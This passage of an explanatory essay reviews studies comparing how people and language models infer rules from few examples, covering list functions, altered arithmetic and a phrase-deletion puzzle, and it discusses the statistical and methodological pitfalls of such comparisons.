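The learner's guesses are easier to examine when they are computer programs. Joshua Rule and colleagues introduced the list-function task, with human data, in 2024. The solver sees a list of numbers before and after a hidden change and predicts the result for a new list. If [2, 2, 2, 2] becomes [2], the rule could be to remove repeats, keep the first number or drop the last three. *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (Parab, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares the human results on 100 such functions with results from two ways of using a language model.

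In the direct method, the model wrote a program straight from the examples. In the other method, hypothesis search, GPT-4o proposed 64 possible rules in plain English and condensed them into eight. It then wrote eight programs for each of the eight, ran them on the examples and revised the ones that failed, up to three times.

| Solver | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| People | 0.521 |
| GPT-4o with hypothesis search | 0.487 |
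| GPT-4o, direct | 0.359 |
| Codex (an earlier OpenAI model for writing code), direct | 0.322 |

These averages cover eleven trials per function, with no examples before the first trial and ten before the last. The second trial comes after exactly one example, but the paper plots trial-by-trial results only as a curve and gives no number for that trial. We therefore can't tell from the averages whether people and GPT-4o favour the same rules after one example.

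Hypothesis search brings the model close to the human average, and Parab and colleagues credit this to using plain-English rules to guide the search. But hypothesis search also made up to 257 calls to the model for each task, while the direct method made only one. Letting the direct method write 257 programs and keep the ones that fit the examples would show how much of the improvement comes from the hypotheses and how much from the extra attempts.

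An automated judge found that 45.4 per cent of the programs that got the test list right didn't implement the true rule. A single test list is often as ambiguous as a single example, so a wrong rule can easily pass. The human score of 0.521 also doesn't measure how many people had found the true rule.

Agreement can be closer when learners get feedback over many trials. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025), people see sets of one to five coloured shapes and learn what makes a shape "wudsy", such as being blue or being the same shape as a yellow object. They get the right answers after every set. Across four experiments, language models predicted people's answers at least as well as the best Bayesian models, which have logical operators such as "and" and "not" built in. The two kinds of model made different predictions about which rules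 people infer, so the language models weren't simply reproducing the Bayesian ones. Unlike in John's puzzle, feedback steers everyone towards the same rule, so the similarity is in how people and models reach the rule and which rules they find hard.

### Inferring a rule and applying it

A wrong answer can come from inferring the wrong rule or from applying the right one badly. This was the issue in the dispute over counting, and it arises in every task where researchers see only the answer. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by changing the rules of arithmetic in nine ways. For example, the plus sign may mean multiplication, every result may be five too high, or the digits of each number may be reversed. Some prompts state the rule without examples, and others give up to 512 examples without the rule.

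| Model | Rule stated, no examples | 512 examples, no rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.4% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81.7% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 87.7% |

The first two models did better with one sentence stating the rule than with 512 examples of it. Their main difficulty was therefore finding the rule. GPT-5 did slightly better with the examples, so finding the rule from hundreds of cases no longer limited its performance.

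Whether a model has more trouble inferring a rule or applying it depends on the rule. With 512 examples, Qwen2.5 72B got 24.9 per cent of the reversed-digit problems right without being told the rule and 85.3 per cent when told it, so its main difficulty was inferring the rule. When the change was to write the result in another number base, it got 36.0 per cent right without being told the rule and only 43.6 per cent when told it, so applying the rule was also hard.

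Much of the apparent failure with a single example disappears under fairer scoring. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to turn the explanation behind each "wrong" answer into a program, and gave credit if the program reproduced both the examples and the answer. This raised GPT-5's score with one example by 59 percentage points, so its strict score can't have been above 41 per cent. The gain shrank quickly with more examples and had almost vanished by 16. A study that scores one-example puzzles against a single intended rule may therefore mostly measure whether the solver prefers the same rule as the designer.

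Strong priors explain another part of the difficulty. When the plus sign meant something else, models often went back to ordinary arithmetic. O'Brien and colleagues then replaced the familiar signs with arbitrary letters, so a problem read "5 A 4" instead of "5 + 4". After eight examples, Qwen2.5 72B got 96.4 per cent right, compared with about 29 per cent when the familiar signs had new meanings. Setting aside a known meaning was much harder than learning what an unknown sign meant. Bayes' rule predicts this, since a rule with a tiny prior needs a lot of evidence to overtake one with a large prior. There is no human comparison, so we don't know whether people would find it equally hard to stop adding when they saw a plus sign.

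More reasoning doesn't always help a model find the rule. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested models, but no people, on transcripts of games with hidden rules. Each chess transcript had 10 to 12 moves, and each piece appeared at least three times. On one unusual chess rule, models that answered directly inferred it 55 to 65 per cent of the time, while their reasoning counterparts did so less than 25 per cent of the time. A year later, reasoning helped on letter strings. GPT-5.4 solved 89.3 per cent of the easier ones with low effort and 99.2 per cent with high effort. The tasks are different, but reasoning evidently doesn't always cause the harm that Jin and colleagues found.

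Current models still have trouble inferring a rule and then acting on it over many steps. In *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), Zheng, Misra and colleagues tested this with text games in which a model infers how the game works from demonstrations and then plays it. The models showed some ability to infer the rules, but it was uneven across the eight tasks, and they also made errors in carrying out the steps. The surface wording of the games made little difference.

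### How the tasks compare

The tasks differ in how many examples they give and in how closely people and models agree:

| Task | Examples per puzzle | People and models |
|---|---|---|
| John's puzzle | 1 | Both prefer whole phrases, people more strongly |
| Letter strings | 1 | Similar with the usual alphabet; older models far worse with new ones, the best 2026 model far better than people |
| Number game | 1 to 4 | Different after one number, similar after three |
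| Words and symbols | 3 to 7 | Similar averages; scrambled order and unrelated words disturb models more |
| List functions | 0 to 10 | Similar averages if the model proposes and tests many rules |
| Logical rules | Many, with feedback | Models predict people's answers well |

Among the tasks with a single example, people and models agreed most closely where ordinary text has many examples of the rule people prefer. Text is full of phrases and alphabetical lists, but it has few lists in which w comes after k, and the older models diverged from people on those. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because o1-mini did not generalize to numbers close to 10 or to multiples of 10, which are also familiar.

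In 2023 and 2024, the question was whether models could match people on puzzles with shuffled alphabets. GPT-5.4 finds the intended rule almost every time, so the remaining difference is that people often miss it. Testing whether such a model still shares people's biases requires puzzles with no intended answer, where differences in accuracy can't affect the comparison.

Two of the models' odd answers, "replace the last letter with c" and "only 10", stay as close as possible to the example. The equally literal rule in John's puzzle is to drop the words "an idea" wherever they occur, which leaves almost every test sentence unchanged. The constituent rate doesn't separate unchanged sentences from rewritten ones, so it can't show whether ChatGPT was also more literal than people on sentences. Counting the unchanged answers separately for people and for ChatGPT would be a simple way to find out.

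## What do such comparisons show about a model's abilities?

The claim that a model agrees with people can mean that they have the same average score, give the same answers to the same puzzles, reach those answers by the same process, or have the same underlying ability. Each of these needs different evidence, and a study can establish one without establishing the others.

### Two learners who both score 60 per cent

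Suppose Ada and Ben each solve ten of John's puzzles after seeing "She had an idea" become "She had". Ada drops the noun phrase after the verb and repeats the sentence unchanged if there isn't one. Ben drops the last two words.

| Number of puzzles | Example | Ada's answer | Ben's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The old man looked at the window | The old man looked at (phrase) | The old man looked at (phrase) |
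| 2 | We put some orders together | We put together (phrase) | We put some (no phrase) |
| 2 | They drove very slowly | unchanged | They drove (phrase) |
| 2 | The tired old dog slept | unchanged | The tired old (no phrase) |

Both remove a complete phrase six times out of ten, so their constituent rates are identical, but they give the same answer to only four puzzles. They succeed or fail together on six, which is hardly more than luck would produce. Two unrelated learners who each succeed 60 per cent of the time would coincide on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 of the puzzles. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

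$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}} = \frac{0.60 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} = 0.17$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

If the experimenter had used only sentences like the one about the window, Ada's and Ben's answers would always have matched. Matching answers are therefore evidence of a shared process only if the rival processes would give different answers to some of the test sentences.

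Ben's answers show which rule he guessed, but they are poor evidence of whether he could pick out a phrase if asked. He could be a professor of syntax and still think that John runs out of breath. The puzzle measures preference rather than ability, so a low constituent rate is weak evidence that a model can't recognize phrases. A high rate is better evidence that it can, provided that no simpler habit would produce the same answers.

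Real comparisons have the same problem. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 language models text versions of 13 psychological experiments and compared the results with the original human data. One was the n-back task, in which a person follows a sequence and responds when an item matches the one a fixed number of places earlier. A lure is an item that matches one at the wrong distance. The models responded to lures more often than to control items, as people do, but they also gave far more false alarms on ordinary items that matched nothing. Looking only at the effect of lures would have made the models seem humanlike.

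*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) compares people and models on the same comprehension questions about seven kinds of difficult sentence, each paired with an easier version. This design helps to separate a model's overall accuracy from whether it has difficulty with the same structures as people. A model could score far above people and still do worst on the same structures, or match their score but do worst on different ones.

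Showing how a model reaches its answers takes evidence from inside the model as well as the answers themselves. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports experiments that altered the internal representations of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, while it transformed sentences. The researchers built one kind of alteration to change a sentence's subject and another to change its object. If the model tracked only word order, each alteration should have worked in both places. For most of the passive sentences, each worked almost only where it was meant to. In one type with a relative clause, however, the alteration for subjects also worked on objects about half the time (0.53). These results are much more direct evidence of structure than an average score, but they concern passives and tense changes, and nobody has shown that the same mechanism produces answers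 to John's puzzle.

### Performance and competence

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge a speaker has, from performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the psychologist Chaz Firestone has argued that comparisons of people and machines should respect this distinction. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define the terms without mentioning knowledge, so that they can apply to a machine. They define performance as how closely behaviour matches some standard of success, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. For example, a student may perform well without competence by cheating, or fail despite having it because of anxiety.

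Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models in only one direction, questioning good scores but taking bad ones at face value.

A test can hide competence by adding a demand unrelated to the ability it measures. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared two ways of testing whether a model knows grammar. One asks the model which of two sentences is better, such as "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The other checks which sentence the model gives the higher probability. The second method often finds knowledge that the first misses. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, conclude that a model's failure when asked about language is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

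John's puzzle is also a question about language, so researchers could measure the probability a model assigns to "We put together", "We put" and "We put some" as John's answer. This would show how much more probable ChatGPT's first choice was than the alternatives, which a single response at temperature 0 can't show. The comparison would need to account for length, because longer answers are usually less probable simply for having more words. Researchers could do this with Llama 3, but many commercial services restrict access to these probabilities.

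Time to think can matter too. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that refines its internal state in steps before it answers. It had to fill a gap in a sentence about mini lamps made from glow sticks in jars, where someone "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few steps it preferred "jars", but after more steps it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks". A researcher who stopped it early would have concluded that it couldn't solve the problem. People facing John's puzzle could think before typing, whereas the ChatGPT model in the deletion study had no separate reasoning stage.

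Sometimes people get more help than the models they are compared with. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people outperformed language models on verb agreement in deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had seen. The deletion study is fairer in this respect because people and ChatGPT read the same story and saw one example.

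### Does failing to delete mean failing to understand?

In their preprint, Liu and colleagues wrote that solvers who deleted nothing, whether people or ChatGPT, "failed to learn that the task suggested them to delete words". But when the reviewer with expertise in language models asked why people's answers varied so much, Liu and colleagues replied in the *Peer Review File* that the task was ambiguous and the instructions never mentioned deletion. On this view, people who reworded a sentence had not made a mistake.

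In the second round of review, the same reviewer (Reviewer 2) made this argument for the models, saying their answers might show "a different type of reasoning or strategy". Liu and colleagues didn't say directly whether a model that deletes nothing has misunderstood. But they largely accepted the reviewer's point when they suggested that ChatGPT was looking for a plausible way of speaking.

The reviewer's argument is stronger. Even a refusal doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability, since ChatGPT did much better on the nonsense puzzles once the demonstrations resembled the test sentences. Extra demonstrations also cut its misses considerably in English, but they hardly helped in Chinese.

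Demanding a perfect rate would also be unfair, because people don't reach one on the newspaper sentences either. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's name for the bias of judging other systems against an inflated picture of human ability. Someone with this bias may expect near-perfect scores from a model but dismiss people's mistakes as slips.

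### Right answers from shallow habits

The opposite error is to credit a model with an ability because it gives the right answers. Ivanova (2023), in *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology*, gives the example of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a 2012 test of everyday knowledge. It uses pairs of sentences, such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small" and the same sentence with "large", and asks what "it" refers to. By 2020 language models scored over 90 per cent. Other researchers then deleted the trophy and the suitcase, or the whole first half of the sentence. Nobody should be able to answer without that information, but the models still did better than chance, which showed that some of their success had come from associations between words.

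A similar control for John's puzzle would leave out the demonstration. The prompt would say that John has a special way of speaking and ask what he would say for "We put some orders together". If ChatGPT still dropped whole phrases almost as often, the original rate would mostly reflect how it shortens sentences in general, and only its choice of phrase could show what it had inferred from the example. People should get the same control, since they may also tend to shorten sentences this way.

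A model that solves a problem differently from people may still be competent at it. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a model that adds numbers by a different method from people's. If the method works for any numbers, the model can add. A lookup table of memorized sums doesn't show competence, even if all its answers are correct, because it fails on new sums. By this standard, a model that uses word statistics to find phrases is competent if it can also find them among unfamiliar words.

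### Three hundred runs are not three hundred people

The charts in the deletion study show error bars for both people and ChatGPT, but only the human bars include differences between individuals.

ChatGPT's bars can be misleadingly narrow. On the English matched sentences, Liu and colleagues report a constituent rate for ChatGPT of 0.87 ± 0.0079. If all 7,200 answers were independent, the 95 per cent interval would be

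$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.87 \times 0.13}{7200}} = \pm 0.0078$$

which is almost exactly what they report. But there were only 30 test sentences, so each came up about 240 times. With 30 demonstrations there were at most 900 different puzzles, and each came up about eight times, usually with the same answer. A standard correction for repeated material divides the number of answers, n, by a factor that depends on the number of answers per sentence, m, and on how alike those answers are, ρ:

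$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If ρ were 0.2, a modest value chosen for illustration, the 7,200 answers would carry about as much information as 148 independent ones, and the interval would be seven times as wide, at ±0.054. The published interval is suitable for predicting ChatGPT's average on another draw from the same sentences, but it is much too narrow for predicting its average on new sentences of the same kind. The problem is smaller for the newspaper sentences of Dataset 1, where each English test sentence appeared about eight times with different demonstrations.

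Running a model 30,000 times instead of 300 would shrink the error bars tenfold but reveal nothing about new sentences or other models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore advises researchers to count independent units, such as distinct prompts, instead of responses. For a claim about language models in general, the relevant units are models. The deletion study tested five, four of them in only one experiment.

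The tiny p-values come from comparing each solver with a program that removes random strings. Many solvers that don't behave like people would pass this test, including one that simply keeps as many words as John kept. ChatGPT passed it on the Chinese matched sentences, although it removed a complete phrase less than half as often as people did.

To show that two rates are the same, researchers need to choose in advance the largest difference they consider unimportant, say five percentage points, and then show that the real difference is smaller. A non-significant result is not enough, because a small experiment can fail to detect a large difference.

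Item-level correlations, such as the 0.447 between people and ChatGPT on the English matched sentences, come closer to measuring human likeness. Noise in either set of scores pulls such figures down:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't noise. *From Prompts to Constructs* gives the example of a measure with a reliability of 0.40, which can't correlate above 0.63 with anything. If people's English scores were that noisy and ChatGPT's were perfectly stable, the observed correlation of 0.447 would imply a true correlation of 0.71. Splitting the participants into two random groups and correlating the two groups' scores would show how well people predict other people, which is the fair benchmark for a model.

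A model and people can differ in how often they give a response even when the correlation between them is perfect. If ChatGPT dropped only the noun phrase exactly 20 percentage points more often than people on every sentence, the correlation would still be 1. A perfect correlation also wouldn't show that they use the same process, since a person and a model may both keep "looked at" together for different reasons.

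### Which models do the results speak for?

All five models in the deletion study date from 2023 or 2024. A short search of preprints and the web found no repetition of the study on any model from 2025 or 2026, including those that reason before they answer, though one may exist. Without such a test, we cannot say how current systems would behave on John's puzzle.

Reasoning could make a model's answers more or less like people's. A reasoning model might list several rules that fit and choose the one most people would, or it might treat John as a made-up character from a linguistics experiment and try to infer which answer the experimenter wants. Results from other tasks don't settle which is more likely. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that explicit reasoning did not always help models on tests adapted from neuropsychology, and that models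 and people failed at different parts of the tasks, though the human group had only 11 members. Hou and colleagues found that larger models were not consistently closer to people.

A replication could start with Llama 3 70B, the only model of the five with public parameters. Researchers could first check that they get the original results, then run newer models on the same puzzles and on new ones. Without that check, they couldn't tell whether a different result came from the model or from a change in the procedure. Ivanova argues more generally for using open models in basic research, because companies can withdraw or update closed ones at any time.

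### Advice on comparing people and models

Ivanova's paper lists 14 recommendations for psychological tests of AI models. Several apply directly to the deletion study:

| Recommendation | In the deletion study |
|---|---|
| Give people and models the same conditions | Same story and one example, but people solved 24 puzzles in a row |
| Add controls for other strategies | Random strings and an untrained network, but no solver that always drops the end of a sentence |
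| Avoid well-known test items | A new puzzle, though models may have read the newspaper sentences |
| Don't rely too much on a model to score answers | GPT-4o rated how grammatical ChatGPT's answers were |
| Say which people are the comparison group | Native speakers in most experiments, bilinguals for the English matched sentences |

The fourth row affects one of the study's findings. Ivanova recommends that the judge at least be a different class of model from the one being tested, and that researchers check its ratings against human ones. The judge, GPT-4o, and the ChatGPT model it rated both come from OpenAI, so a preference for its own family's style could make ChatGPT's answers look more grammatical than people's.

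The first recommendation is harder to follow than it seems, because the same instructions can mean different things to a person and a model. A participant knows that this is an experiment, that the answer should be short, and that someone will read it. ChatGPT might need to be told these things. But adding "use only words from the sentence" would rule out paraphrases and give away part of the rule. *From Prompts to Constructs* describes this trade-off. With a vague prompt, the model may solve a different task, while with a very specific one, the study measures how well the model follows instructions. A vague prompt is probably better for studying inductive bias, as long as the analysis counts paraphrases as answers, not errors.

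*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) recommends varying the prompt deliberately, recording the exact wording, version and settings, testing several models and checking outputs against human data. Under the validity-guided workflow, researchers should also publish their prompts, analysis plan and the limits of their intended claims before collecting data. Publishing these in advance matters more with models than with people, because researchers can easily try another prompt and keep the one that gives the most interesting result.

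### Are language models good models of human learning?

Loo and colleagues make the best case for language models as a possible new theory of how people represent concepts such as "wudsy", including where those concepts come from. Earlier neural networks that reasoned logically did so because their designers had built logic into the network or its training. Language models have a general design and learn by predicting text, yet they predicted people's answers about "wudsy" shapes as well as the best Bayesian models did, without simply reproducing those models.

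The last part of that argument is the weakest, because people learn from far fewer words. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* estimates that an English-speaking child has experienced at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. The paper also reports that, since about 2022, models that predict words better have matched people's reading times worse, because they remember more than people do. For example, readers may not know that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, so the name surprises them, but a large model can predict it. People also stumble badly over "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb, while models predict only mild difficulty.

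The paper doesn't reject language models as tools for studying people, but it calls for models with more humanlike memory and notes that models trained on less text already match people's reading times better. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* goes further and advises psychologists not to use language models in place of participants, arguing that the models' resemblance to people doesn't generalize reliably.

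Some of these objections matter less for John's puzzle than for reading. The sentences stay on the screen, so a model's perfect memory of the prompt gives it little advantage. But its long-term memory of ordinary phrases could help a great deal, and that is the kind of memory in which it differs most from a child.

Liu and colleagues note that people and models acquire language in different ways, from different amounts and kinds of data, and argue only that both end up with a representation that explains their behaviour. A preference for whole phrases in ChatGPT would show that a system can acquire such a preference without designers building grammar into it, although its training text may have included grammar lessons and labelled sentences. It wouldn't show that the amount of language a child encounters is enough. Testing that would require a model trained on about 100 million words of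 ordinary language. Such a model might not be able to follow a puzzle about John, so researchers would have to compare the probabilities it gives to different answers, as Hu and Frank did with grammatical sentences.
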